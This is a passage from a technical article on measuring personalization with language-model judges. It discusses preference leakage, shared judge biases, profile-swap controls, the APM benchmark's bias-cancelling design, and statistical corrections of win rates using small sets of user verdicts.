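Self-preference concerns answers that the judge or a related model wrote. Preference leakage is a less visible form of the same problem, in which the judge's family helped to create something else in the experiment. It can enter through several routes:

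- **Training data.** In the Personalized Soups test, where GPT-4 supplied both the training preferences and the verdicts, the candidate may have learned GPT-4's reading of "friendly" or "concise" rather than a real user's.
- **Users and profiles.** The judge's family may write the user profiles or simulate the users, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in an experiment that it also judged.
- **The comparator's answers.** Here the leak works against the candidate, because the judge may favor the comparator's familiar style.

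Model family can also affect the verdict through the prompts, and the vibe-testing study offers some evidence of this. When Qwen3 32B replaced GPT-5.1 in rewriting the problems, and GPT-5.1 was dropped as a judge, GPT-5.1's win rate against GPT-OSS-20B for the beginner fell from 77% to 40%. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that dropping the judge is a likely reason, but this can't explain most of the fall. On the problems GPT-5.1 had rewritten, Qwen3 14B alone gave it 72%, and even if GPT-5.1 had voted for itself every time, the other two judges must have given it at least 65% on average.

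Much of the fall therefore seems to come from the new prompts. GPT-5.1 may have written requests that suited its own style of answer, or it may have portrayed the beginner better. An evaluator can distinguish leakage from better material by changing one thing at a time, first having an unrelated model judge the same answers, then keeping the judges and having another model rewrite the material. Changing the judge takes little work because the answers already exist. Replacing training data or simulated users can mean repeating the whole experiment, so it is better to choose unrelated models at the start.

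### Do several judges make independent errors?

A panel of judges from different developers limits the influence of any one model's preferences. How much it improves accuracy depends on whether the judges make different mistakes. In PRISM-X, GPT-4o correctly predicted a user's choice between two answers 61% of the time. The majority vote of three judges with that accuracy would be right 66% of the time if their errors were independent, but only 61% of the time if they all made the same errors.

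Judges from different model families are likely to share errors. Zarei and colleagues' four judges all favored longer summaries, and their position bias depended mostly on the prompt's layout rather than on which company made the model. If every judge on a panel gets each pair in the same order, they can therefore all make the same mistake. In personalized evaluation, the judges also get the same user profile, so if it leaves out the fact that explains the user's choice, adding more models won't supply it.

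Using judges from different developers doesn't guarantee different verdicts either. In the vibe-testing study, GPT-5.1 agreed with GPT-OSS-20B, also from OpenAI, on 78% of verdicts and with Qwen3 14B on 79%. Agreement alone can't show whether the judges' errors are independent, because judges also agree when they are right. The evaluator needs some verdicts from users to check this. If two judges are each wrong on 30% of pairs and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 9%. If both are wrong on 20%, the second judge adds much less information than it seems to.

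Zhang and colleagues train a small neural network to adjust each judge's ratings toward the average of all ten judges on a panel. On 100 new prompts, this raised the average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81. They warn that the average will keep any bias that most judges share, and that an exceptionally good judge may become slightly less accurate. The second risk is greater with personalized answers, because one judge may make good use of the profile while the others mostly reward general quality. Testing each judge with and without the profile would identify such a judge before its ratings are adjusted.

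Using three judges and both answer orders takes six calls per pair. If the budget allows only two calls, one unrelated judge that sees both orders is usually better than two judges that see the same order. Swapping the order always cancels any constant advantage of position, while the benefit of a second judge depends on how its errors differ from the first judge's.

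## Telling personalization apart from general quality

A judge can confuse fit to the user with general quality even when the order of the answers is swapped and their lengths are matched. When asked which answer suits a user better, it can pick the better-written one or the one that sounds more personal. Either can give a high win rate to a candidate model that has learned nothing about the user.

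### Answers that only pretend to know the user

Spohn and colleagues demonstrated both habits while building their benchmark, APM. They had Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, answer each of 100 prompts three times: once without special instructions, once in a warm style, and once as if it knew the user well, though it received no information about any user. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a far smaller model, also answered every prompt. GPT-OSS-120B then rated the answers for general quality and for personalization. It made one of the personalization ratings with a description of an invented user and another without any description.

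| Answers | General quality | Personalization, judge given an invented user | Personalization, judge given no user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, no instructions | 8.06 | 0.81 | 1.90 |
| Large model, acting as if it knew the user | 6.46 | 1.78 | 8.89 |
| Large model, warm style | 7.62 | 1.10 | 3.92 |
| Small model, no instructions | 4.98 | 0.68 | 1.55 |

Pretending to know the user raised an answer's personalization score from 0.81 to 1.78 even when the judge had a description of the user to check it against, and from 1.90 to 8.89 when the judge had no description. The judge also rated these answers lower on general quality, so the higher personalization scores came from the personal tone and not from better writing.

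Scores of 0.81 and 1.78 are both very low. (The scale supposedly ran from 1 to 10, so the judge must have given some zeros.) The judge rated neither set of answers as very personal, which a win rate would not show.

Neither model had any information about the user, but the small model's personalization scores were 16–18% lower than the large model's. A candidate built on a stronger model can therefore seem more personal just because it writes better.

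### When people compare personalized and generic answers

Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, tested how closely judging models and people agree about personalized answers. Their data cover 50 real users and 550 conversations. Most of the users came from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. A language model extracted facts about the users, such as "user is a Java developer", and human annotators decided which facts were relevant to new prompts. Five models then wrote answers using the relevant facts.

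Three annotators hired through the crowdwork site Prolific compared each personalized answer with a generic one, in random order. For each relevant fact, they rated which answer they preferred given that fact, from 1 (strongly the generic answer) to 5 (strongly the personalized one). They gave 1,101 ratings across 80 pairs of answers. The same five models also served as judges.

| Judge | Average rating | Correlation with the human ratings |
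|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 3.18 | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |

Annotators preferred the generic answer or had no preference in 54.6% of cases. Their average rating of 3.18 was slightly on the personalized side of neutral. Every model judge rated the personalized answers more favorably than the annotators did.

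The correlations look poor, but the annotators' ratings had a correlation of only 0.325 with each other. If that is an average over pairs of annotators, a fourth person with similar judgment would have a correlation of about 0.44 with the average of the three. Llama and Claude were therefore not far behind a human rater at telling which personalized answers were better.

The inflated ratings matter more for a win rate. Llama had both the highest correlation and the highest average rating, which is possible because adding the same bonus to every personalized answer doesn't change the correlation. A win rate against generic answers includes the whole bonus, so a judge can rank personalized answers reasonably well and still exaggerate how often they beat generic ones.

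One cause seems to be that several of the open models, when used as judges, rated answers higher for mentioning a fact about the user. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a reply that opens with "Given your interest in machine learning" but adapts nothing else. Such mentions made little difference to the ratings from human annotators (0.03 points) or GPT-5.4 (−0.07), while Claude rated these answers 0.39 points lower. Models that mentioned user facts more often in their own answers also favored such mentions more as judges (a rank correlation of 0.90, though from only five models). A candidate that often mentions user facts may therefore score higher with a judge that does the same.

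The annotators were judging on behalf of users they didn't know, and those users had never asked the questions, which came from a separate dataset. The 54.6% therefore doesn't measure how often the users themselves would have seen no benefit. A user might enjoy a reference to their hobby that means nothing to an annotator, or might find it intrusive.

Tests with real users give no more reason to trust model judges. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) studied AI tools that write personalized research reports and tested whether four model judges could predict which parts each user would like. None did better than always guessing the more common verdict.

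*Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) seems to contradict this, because its judge agreed with the majority of human annotators on 90% of 419 comparisons. But the annotators, nine computer science graduate students, were also third parties, and they were asked to pick the answer that was "more personalized and useful". A judge can do well on that question by picking the more useful answer. Some of the pairs may also have been easy to judge, since the comparisons included answers from models before and after fine-tuning.

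### Judging the same answers under another user's profile

The easiest control is to keep the answers, replace the user profile in the judge's prompt with someone else's, and run the judge again. Suppose the candidate wins 64% of comparisons under the right profile and 60% under a random one. Only 4 of the 14 points above 50% depend on the user, because the other 10 remain when the profile belongs to a stranger.

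The other 10 points could come from better writing, a personal tone or a preference that most people share. If 80% of users want short answers, a randomly chosen stranger probably wants them too, and the candidate will still win when judged against that person's profile. Excluding these points is right if the question is what knowing the individual adds, because a model trained on everyone's preferences could also have learned to be brief.

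Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench Pro*, report a published use of this control. Seven AI assistants answered 1,000 queries based on real conversations with a Chinese chatbot. They answered each query once with a short profile of the user and once without. The profile covered seven things, including age, region, education and how readily the user complained. The judge was a model trained on pairs of answers in which a user had asked for a second attempt. It compared the two answers under three conditions:

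| What the judge knew about the user | Win rate of the answer written with the profile |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.5% |
| A scrambled profile | about 41% |
| The true profile | 45.2% |

The true profile raised the win rate by 7.7 points. Scrambling the profile cut the rise to about 3.3 points, so about 4.4 points, or 57% of the rise, depended on using the right profile.

The answers written with the profile lost overall, but the control shows that they fit their users to some extent. The profile seems to have made the answers worse in other ways. Most of the assistants wrote shorter answers when they had the profile, and those that shortened their answers most also lost most often.

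A small gap between the right profile and a wrong one can also mean that the judge can't use profiles. Hong and colleagues tested their judge for this on 800 pairs where they knew the user's choice. The profile raised the judge's accuracy from 76.9% to 81.9%. Text of the same kind with no useful content changed accuracy by only 0.1 points, while reversing all seven facts changed it by 7.3 points. Other evaluators should run a similar check before concluding that a candidate isn't personalized.

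Reversing a profile is a harsher test than swapping it, because the new profile contradicts the old one. *EMPA* (2026), which evaluates empathy in conversations, reversed what the user wanted and rescored the same 251 replies. The scores fell by 1.22 on average. This shows that the scoring depends on the user, but the size of the fall is hard to interpret because all the replies had scored above zero the first time. Replies picked for their good scores tend to score somewhat lower the second time, even if nothing else changes.

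### Choosing the wrong user

A random stranger differs from the user in more than taste. If the user asks about software and the stranger's profile is all about gardening, the judge may react to the mismatch in topic. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) measured how much topic mismatch matters when sorting news articles into categories, a task with right answers. They swapped the history given to the model under test rather than the profile given to a judge, but the same problem applies to judges.

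| History given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own articles | 79.4% |
| Other users' articles, matched by category and similar in text | 78.4% |
| A similar user's articles | 75.8% |
| A random user's articles | 69.2% |

Swapping the user's own history for a random one produces a gap of 10 points. The gap shrinks to 3.6 points when the replacement comes from a similar user, and to 0.9 when its articles are matched one by one to the user's own. The article categories, without any text, reproduced 86% of the gap between the user's own history and a random one. So most of the apparent benefit of the user's history came from its topics.

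Romanova and colleagues also found that the advantage over a similar user's history was 3.2 points for users in the training data but only 0.65 points for new users (95% interval −1.1 to 2.2). The test should therefore include new users, unless the product will serve only users in the training data.

An evaluator should run the control with both a random user and a similar one. The random user makes the gap too large if topics differ, while the similar user can make it too small, because people with similar interests often have similar tastes and an answer that suits one may suit the other. *Less Is Personal* (2026) uses five such replacements, ranging from single content-matched records to whole profiles, and warns that even these comparisons don't isolate the effect of who the user is.

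The swap also works for judges that learn from a user's past verdicts. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) compared predictions based on a person's own earlier judgments with predictions based on other people's. With one example, the source of the judgment made almost no difference, but the advantage of using the person's own grew with more examples. The person's own examples gave better predictions for 20 of 21 people on helpfulness and 15 of 21 on harmlessness. *SenseJudge* did not include this check. It needed no extra calls to the judge in *PERSONAJUDGE*, because several people had rated each item and the predictions for all of them already existed.

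Another way to use a second user is to make that user's answer the opponent. The candidate answers the same prompt for Anna and for Ben, and the judge compares the two answers once under each profile. The candidate wins a comparison when the judge picks the answer written for the user whose profile is in use. A judge that ignores the profiles will pick the same answer both times, which gives one win and one loss, so the win rate is exactly 50%. General quality and a personal tone therefore cancel out. Apart from chance, any win rate above 50% comes from the match between answer and user, though it can still include differences in topic.

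### A comparator that learned from everyone

A comparison model trained on everyone's pooled choices gets most of the general improvement that the personalized model gets from extra training. PRISM-X used such a comparison model, and its participants saw only a marginal difference between the two.

Training this second model takes more compute than a profile swap. Deleting the user information from the personalized model avoids that training but can exaggerate the benefit of personalization, because a model that has learned to rely on a history does worse without one. With the user's history, Romanova and colleagues' model did 4.8 points better than with the history removed, but only 2.3 points better than a model trained without histories from the start.

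Comparing against the pooled model doesn't correct for a judge's bias toward a personal tone. The candidate may mention the user's job and hobbies, which the pooled model can't do, and a judge that rewards such mentions will favor the candidate even if the mentions add nothing. The evaluator should therefore also repeat this comparison under wrong profiles.

### Asking about quality and fit separately

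A single question about which answer is better for the user leaves the judge to decide how much quality should count. *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025) asks two questions instead: which answer responds better to the prompt, and which is better tailored to the user. It then combines the two win rates, without ties, into one score. The formula simplifies to

score = personalization win rate + quality win rate − 1

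A candidate that wins 70% on personalization and 40% on quality scores 0.10, the same as a less personal candidate that wins 40% on personalization and 70% on quality. Reporting the two win rates side by side is better.

Asking a separate question about personalization won't help if the judge can't tell good personalization from bad. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tested whether model judges could tell if an answer made appropriate use of what was known about the user. When an answer used too little of this information, the judges labeled it as using too much 26.6% of the time.

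Judges may find it easier to compare answers on one quality at a time. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 21 judges compared about 50,000 pairs of answers on up to 87 qualities, such as clarity and detail. The judges often agreed about which answer had more of a quality even when they disagreed about which was better overall. Much of that disagreement came from weighting the qualities differently. For personalized answers, the weights should come from the user. If a judge finds one answer more detailed, for example, the user's profile can be used to determine whether that user wants detail.

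Fu, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *PREF*, have a language model write a separate scoring guide for each user in three steps:

1. **General guide.** The model lists what any good answer to the question should do, such as being accurate and complete, without considering the user.
2. **User's guide.** It reorders the list to fit the user's preferences and adds anything missing. For someone who dislikes fish and asks for a Japanese dish, it might add that the dish should contain no fish.
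3. **Score.** It scores each answer against the user's guide.

With GPT-4.1 Mini, the second step added 153 points to the 1,986 in the general guides. About a quarter of the added points were things to avoid. A reader can see from the guide why an answer lost, which isn't possible with a verdict alone.

Fu and colleagues tested PREF on 200 questions with four answers each, only one of which suited the user's stated preference. It picked that answer 92–98% of the time, depending on the model. The same kinds of models had scored 84–91% when they answered the questions themselves with a reminder to consider the preference.

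This is weaker evidence for the user's guide than it seems. Skipping the second step left accuracy almost unchanged for Llama 3 70B, at about 97%. The scoring step normally receives the user's preference as well as the guide, so the model may have applied the preference directly. If it didn't receive the preference, the right answers must have been recognizable without knowing the user, and the test wouldn't measure personalization. The questions were also about clear likes and dislikes, which are easier to check than a preference for a certain tone.

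PREF's final score still mixes general quality with fit to the user. To tell them apart, an evaluator should score the answers against both guides or separately report the points that came from the user's preferences.

### How APM cancels the judge's bias

APM narrows the judge's task further, to rating how strongly an answer shows a certain style, such as persuasive or casual. The judge isn't told who the user is. A formula then determines whether the user likes that style. Because Spohn and colleagues set the preferences at random, a bias toward any style helps as often as it hurts.

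A run of the benchmark works like this:

1. **Traits.** Each simulated user has one of ten writing traits, such as enthusiastic or anxious, or its opposite.
2. **Mapping.** The benchmark randomly links each trait to one of ten answer styles, and randomly decides whether users with the trait want that style or want to avoid it. In one run, enthusiastic users may want persuasive answers. In the next, they may want answers that aren't casual.
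3. **History.** A language model rewrites ordinary prompts in the user's manner. Two of these make up the user's history.
4. **Training.** The personalization method learns from 4,000 users, whose scores for any answer it can request. It knows the list of styles but not the traits or the mapping.
5. **Test.** For each of 1,000 new users, the method sees the history and a new prompt, and has to infer what style the user wants.

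In the formulas, aᵢ is 1 if the user has trait i, −1 if they have its opposite and 0 otherwise. Cⱼᵢ is the entry of the mapping that links trait i to style j, and Jⱼ is the judge's rating of the answer for style j:

preference for style j = sum over traits i of Cⱼᵢ × aᵢ

reward = sum over styles j of (preference for style j) × Jⱼ

Under the theorem, a model that ignores the user's history has an expected reward of zero, whatever the judge's biases. This holds if every entry of the mapping averages zero over the random draws and the mapping is independent of the user's traits, the prompt and the answer.

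The proof substitutes the first formula into the second and takes the average:

expected reward = sum over i and j of E[Cⱼᵢ × aᵢ × Jⱼ]

= sum over i and j of E[Cⱼᵢ] × E[aᵢ × Jⱼ]

= 0, because every E[Cⱼᵢ] is zero

The second line follows from independence. Suppose a judge overrates persuasiveness and gives every answer a 9 for it. For a user whose trait is linked to persuasiveness, the score adds 9 to the reward in half of the mappings and subtracts 9 in the other half. The second line doesn't hold for a model that has learned the mapping, because its answers depend on the mapping.

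An expected reward of zero does not guarantee a 50% win rate. Suppose an entry of the mapping is 1 with 75% probability and −3 with 25% probability. Its average is zero, but a user with the linked trait wants the style 75% of the time, so the answer with more of it would win 75% of comparisons. For a 50% win rate, the user's list of preferences must be as likely as the same list with every sign reversed.

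This is enough because two answers that both ignore the history have a 50% win rate against each other, if ties count as half a win. Reversing the user's preferences turns every win for the first answer into a loss of the same size. The original and reversed preferences are equally likely, so wins and losses are too.

Spohn and colleagues also applied random directions to the answers from their demonstration, keeping or reversing the judge's rating with equal probability for each prompt and style. The average scores for the four sets of answers were all between 5.40 and 5.52, close to the neutral value of 5.5. Answers no longer scored higher for pretending to know the user or for coming from the larger model.

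### The results, and what artificial preferences leave out

Spohn and colleagues tested several methods with ten random mappings each. They report the number of users for whom the personalized answer scored higher than the unpersonalized one, divided by the number for whom it scored lower. A ratio of 1.79 is a win rate of 1.79/2.79, or about 64%, excluding ties.

| Method | Qwen3.5-27B: wins per loss | Win rate | Llama 3.1 8B: wins per loss | Win rate |
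|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 1.04 | 51% | 1.01 | 50% |
| Examples from similar users | 1.17 | 54% | 0.99 | 50% |
| Summaries of similar users' preferences | 1.16 | 54% | 0.98 | 49% |
| Routing | 1.79 | 64% | 1.40 | 58% |
| Told the user's true preference | 2.88 | 74% | 1.64 | 62% |

The best method, routing, trains a small classifier to predict the user's strongest preference from the history, then tells the model to follow it. Its win rate rose to 69% on the larger model when the history had four prompts instead of two. Even a model given the true preference won 74% of the time, partly because some questions leave little room for style and the ordinary answer sometimes suits the user by chance. A win rate of 64% is therefore more than half of what was possible in this test.

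The theorem guarantees a fair baseline of 50%, but it does not guarantee that the whole margin above 50% is reliable. GPT-OSS-120B rewrote the prompts, scored the training answers and judged the results, so preference leakage may have inflated routing's win rate.

The larger limitation is that the preferences are arbitrary. In real life, how people write often indicates what they want. A beginner's question usually calls for a simpler explanation, and a good assistant should use that knowledge. By design, such knowledge doesn't help on APM, so a model that has learned to guess real users' preferences well could still score 50%. Doing well on APM shows that a method can learn new links between writing style and preference from thousands of users' scores, which a real company may not have.

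The simulated users also reveal their traits more clearly in their prompts than real people do. The phrase "nervous about" was over 6,000 times as common in the prompts of anxious simulated users as in those of simulated users without that trait. Real people's preferences also change with the task. No person judged whether the winning answers were noticeably better to read.

APM is therefore a good way to compare how well methods pick up hidden preferences, especially if the judge has strong biases. Swapping real profiles is less rigorous, but it suits claims about actual users because it tests preferences that people really have.

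## Correcting a win rate with a small set of human judgments

If users judge some of the same comparisons as the judge, an evaluator can measure the judge's errors and correct the win rate for them. The comparisons with both kinds of verdict form the calibration set. Leaving ties aside, two numbers describe the judge's accuracy:

- **Sensitivity (q1)** is how often the judge picks the candidate when the user prefers the candidate.
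- **Specificity (q0)** is how often the judge picks the comparator when the user prefers the comparator.

### From the judged rate to the true rate

The judge's wins for the candidate include the true wins it recognizes and the losses it mistakes for wins:

judged rate = q1 × true rate + (1 − q0) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (judged rate + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

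Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply it to language models used as judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

Suppose a judge gives the candidate a win rate of 62%. If q1 is 0.70 and q0 is 0.65, the true rate is 0.27/0.35, or about 77%. If q1 is 0.85 and q0 is 0.55, the judge awards the candidate 45% of the comparisons it should lose. The true rate is then 0.17/0.40, or 42.5%, so the candidate loses more often than it wins.

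Both judges agree with users about equally often, on 69% and 68% of comparisons, so evaluators should report q1 and q0 separately.

### Why the corrected rate is so uncertain

The correction divides by q0 + q1 − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses or always picks the candidate. A small denominator magnifies every error. An error of one point in the judged rate becomes 2.5 points in the corrected rate when the denominator is 0.40, and 20 points when it is 0.05.

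Errors in q1 and q0 matter too. In the second case above, changing q0 from 0.50 to 0.60 moves the corrected rate from 34% to 49%. The interval around the corrected rate must therefore include the sampling error of the calibration set. Lee and colleagues start from this approximation:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

Here p is the judged rate, θ is the corrected rate, and n is the number of comparisons that have only a judge's verdict. In the calibration set, users preferred the candidate m1 times and the comparator m0 times. Collecting more judge verdicts increases n, which shrinks only the first term.

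The table applies this to both cases, with 1,000 comparisons for the judge alone and 200 randomly chosen ones that users also judged. The margins are for 95% confidence.

| Estimate | q1 = 0.70, q0 = 0.65 | q1 = 0.85, q0 = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Judged rate | 62% ± 3 | 62% ± 3 |
| Corrected, treating q1 and q0 as exact | 77% ± 9 | 42.5% ± 8 |
| Corrected, including calibration error | 77% ± 20 | 42.5% ± 17 |
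| The 200 user verdicts alone | 77% ± 6 | 42.5% ± 7 |

The judged rate has the narrowest interval and is wrong in both cases. The corrected rate is right on average but so uncertain that the second case no longer clearly shows a loss. Counting the 200 user verdicts gives a much better answer, because the correction uses them only to estimate the judge's error rates, not the win rate directly.

### Tests on Chatbot Arena votes

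Lee and colleagues tested the correction on the win rates of six older models, including GPT-4 and Vicuna-13B, treating visitors' votes on Chatbot Arena as the truth. They used a random 10% of the votes for calibration, estimated the win rates on the rest, and repeated this 100 times. With GPT-4.1-mini as judge, the correction brought the average bias close to zero for all six models. The 95% intervals contained the true rate 95–99% of the time, but they were 18–27 percentage points wide.

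The correction's effect on the ranking of the six models depended on the judge and on the share of votes used for calibration. With Gemini 3 Flash as judge, the uncorrected win rates never gave exactly the right order, while the corrected ones did in 37% of trials. With GPT-4.1, the uncorrected order was already right in 86% of trials, and the correction reduced this to 46% by adding noise. When 40% of the votes went to calibration, the correction also improved the ranking with GPT-4.1, raising the share of trials with the right order from 61% to 75%.

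Lee and colleagues also worked out when the correction beats counting the human verdicts alone. A judge that is equally accurate on wins and losses must be right more than about 85% of the time, even with unlimited judge verdicts. None of the seven judges they tested on comparisons with Alpaca-13B, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, where judging was easier.

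### When error rates come from another model

Reusing one calibration set for several candidates would save human labels. This is valid if q1 and q0 are the same for every candidate, even if the candidates' true win rates differ. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that it can fail badly when q1 and q0 change between candidates.

Fiedler had two judges assess the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-choice questions, with the final answers removed. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but one of the judges, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with error rates measured on Qwen's answers widened this gap to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49). The correction's denominator was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from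 its wrong ones.

Checking whether the error rates differ is useful but not enough. In mathematics, the models were almost equally accurate, and the difference between the two denominators could have been due to chance. Yet the shared correction still put Gemma 6–9 points behind, depending on the judge, with intervals that excluded a tie.

Win rates have the same problem. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o-mini's verdicts with Chatbot Arena votes on matchups between Claude Opus 4 and other models. The judge's specificity was 0.74 when the opponent was Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.44 when it was Qwen3-235B. Each figure comes from a calibration set of about 49 comparisons, so part of the gap may be due to chance.

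If those estimates are right, the judge would give Claude a win rate of about 62% against Qwen, while the human win rate was 45%. Correcting the 62% with the error rates from the Gemini comparisons would raise it to 84%, even further from the human rate.

Personalized candidates are especially likely to change a judge's error rates, because some judges favor an answer for any mention of a fact about the user. A calibration set built from unpersonalized answers would not show this change, so each pairing of candidate and comparator needs its own human labels.

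### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses the human labels more directly. It takes the judged rate on the unlabeled comparisons and adds the average difference between users' and judge's verdicts on the labeled ones. A refinement called PPI++ also decides how much weight the judge deserves:

estimate = users' rate on labeled comparisons + λ × (judged rate on unlabeled − judged rate on labeled)

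Suppose users prefer the candidate in 42.5% of 200 labeled comparisons. The judge gives it a win rate of 64% on the same comparisons and 62% on 1,000 others. The labeled sample therefore seems to favor the candidate slightly, so the estimate should be a little lower than 42.5%. Basic prediction-powered inference sets λ to 1 and gives 40.5%. For the second judge above, the best λ is about 0.35, which gives 41.8%.

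If the judge is useless, PPI++ sets λ near zero and the estimate is close to the users' own win rate, which avoids the sensitivity formula's problem of dividing by a number near zero. PPI++ also handles ties easily because it works with averages, so a tie can count as half a win in both the users' and the judge's verdicts. The sensitivity formula would need a larger table of error rates to handle ties.

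Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, even basic prediction-powered inference is at least as precise as the sensitivity formula. In their Chatbot Arena test, which used 10% of the votes (41–49) as labels, the 90% intervals were 27–30 points wide with PPI++ and 76–96 points wide with the formula. The usual calculation from those labels alone would give an interval about 23–26 points wide, so the judging models seem to have added nothing useful.

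A stronger judge can add a lot to a small set of human ratings, even if it is biased. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives an example with simulated ratings out of 25. Instructions to write plainly improved answers by 1.5 points but also made them shorter. Although the judge seemed to agree very well with the human ratings, it rewarded length and rated the plain answers 0.08 points lower. With 15 human ratings for each version, the corrected difference was 1.43 points in favor of plain writing (95% interval 0.53 to 2.32).

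Prediction-powered inference requires a random choice of which comparisons to label. If users label only the comparisons they find interesting, or an older test with a different true win rate supplies the labels, the estimate can be biased. The sensitivity formula can handle a different win rate, but only if the judge's error rates carry over. (Newer versions of prediction-powered inference, such as the one in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), allow earlier results to guide which comparisons people label next.)

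Arawjo also warns against adjusting the judge's prompt on the labeled comparisons, because the judge would then appear more accurate than it is. An evaluator can make this mistake unknowingly with a personalized judge, because its prompt often contains the user's past verdicts, which may also be among the labeled comparisons. The evaluator should split each user's verdicts, giving some to the judge as evidence and keeping the others for the correction.

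### Whose verdicts count as the truth

Lee and colleagues treat the human verdict as the truth. For personalized answers, that verdict has to come from the user. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), two of the paper's authors checked a judge that compares answers for different kinds of students. The judge picked the same answer as they did in 119 of the 142 comparisons where they agreed with each other. The paper acknowledges that these authors were not students of those kinds, so correcting a win rate with their labels would estimate what two researchers think the students want.

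Error rates can also differ between users. Suppose half the users like long answers and half like short ones, and the judge favors length:

| Users | True win rate | q1 | q0 | Judged rate | Corrected with pooled error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer long answers | 80% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 82% | 104% |
| Prefer short answers | 40% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 36% | 16% |
| Everyone | 60% | 0.80 | 0.725 | 59% | 60% |

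The pooled correction gives exactly the right win rate for all users together but badly wrong rates for each group, including an impossible 104%. The overall rate would also be wrong if the test set had a different mix of users from the calibration set.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the judge's error rates separately for each group and weight the results by group size. Each group then has few labels, so their method restricts q1 and q0 to a range that the labels make plausible. This adds a little bias but reduces noise, and it lowered the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. They formed groups by the judge's confidence, but an evaluator could use users' stated preferences instead.

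Correcting for each user is rarely practical. A judge might also be fairly accurate just by guessing each person's usual answer. *PERSONAJUDGE* was not significantly more accurate than always predicting the label that each person used most. If a judge guessed this way when choosing between two models, the correction's denominator would be zero for every user.

*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) corrects for a simpler difference, which is that some people rate everything higher than others do. It shifts the judge's ratings to match the user's average past rating. This makes sense for predicting satisfaction, but applying it separately to each of two models would erase the difference between their average ratings.

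Users also contradict themselves, as PRISM-X showed. If users with stable preferences accidentally pick the other answer 10% of the time, a candidate that 70% of them prefer will get 66% of the votes. The correction estimates the 66%, because it can only reproduce the kind of verdict in the calibration set. That is the right figure if the win rate is meant to measure what users choose in the moment. To estimate the stable preference, the evaluator would have to ask some users again later and measure how often their choices change.

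### How many labels a useful correction needs

In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels produce an interval narrower than 10 points, partly because the interval can't extend below zero. The example's judged rate of 30% and specificity of 0.70 correspond to a true rate of zero. At a judged rate of 50%, 200 labels would give an interval about 21 points wide.

More typically, the true win rate is near 50% and the evaluator wants a 95% margin of error of five points either way. With user verdicts alone, the evaluator would need 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05², or about 380 labels. For a judge that is right with probability q on both wins and losses, let J = 2q − 1. With unlimited verdicts from that judge, the evaluator would need about 380 × (1 − J²)/J² user labels using the sensitivity formula, or 380 × (1 − J²) using PPI++.

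| Judge's accuracy | Labels with the sensitivity formula | Labels with PPI++ |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 7,550 | 370 |
| 73% | 1,430 | 300 |
| 82% | 550 | 230 |
| 90% | 220 | 140 |

The top two rows match GPT-4o's accuracy in PRISM-X and GPT-4's on the original PRISM answers. A newer judge isn't necessarily more accurate. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences between models 68% of the time, even though it didn't have to predict any particular user's taste.

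Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, also found that the sensitivity formula rarely reduces the number of human labels needed. They had eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. Even under ideal conditions, only 6 of the 56 pairings needed fewer human labels than checking the answers directly. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have taken four times as many labels as direct checking. GPT-5.5's answers were mostly correct, so a judge could score well while missing many of the wrong ones.

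These counts assume independent comparisons. If people differ, twenty verdicts from each of ten users contain less information than one verdict from each of 200 users. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that standard methods for grouped data give intervals that are too narrow when there are few groups. Recruiting more users is therefore better than collecting many verdicts from each.

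Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels for each condition and never fewer than 15. That is enough to apply PPI++, but with 30 labels and a weak judge the margin of error would still be about 18 points either way. A pilot of this size is more useful for estimating the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and users' verdicts. Arawjo considers the judge worth using when this squared correlation is at least 0.4 and too poor when it is below 0.2. For the kind of judge in the table, those thresholds correspond to about 82% and 72% accuracy.

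With a judge that is 61% accurate, adding unlimited judge verdicts to 200 user verdicts would give about the same precision as 210 user verdicts alone. In PRISM-X, the advantage of personalized over pooled training was the size of the gap between a 53% win rate and 50%. Detecting a gap that small would take roughly 1,000 user verdicts, with or without such a judge. The evaluator would do better to spend the whole budget on users and report their win rate directly.

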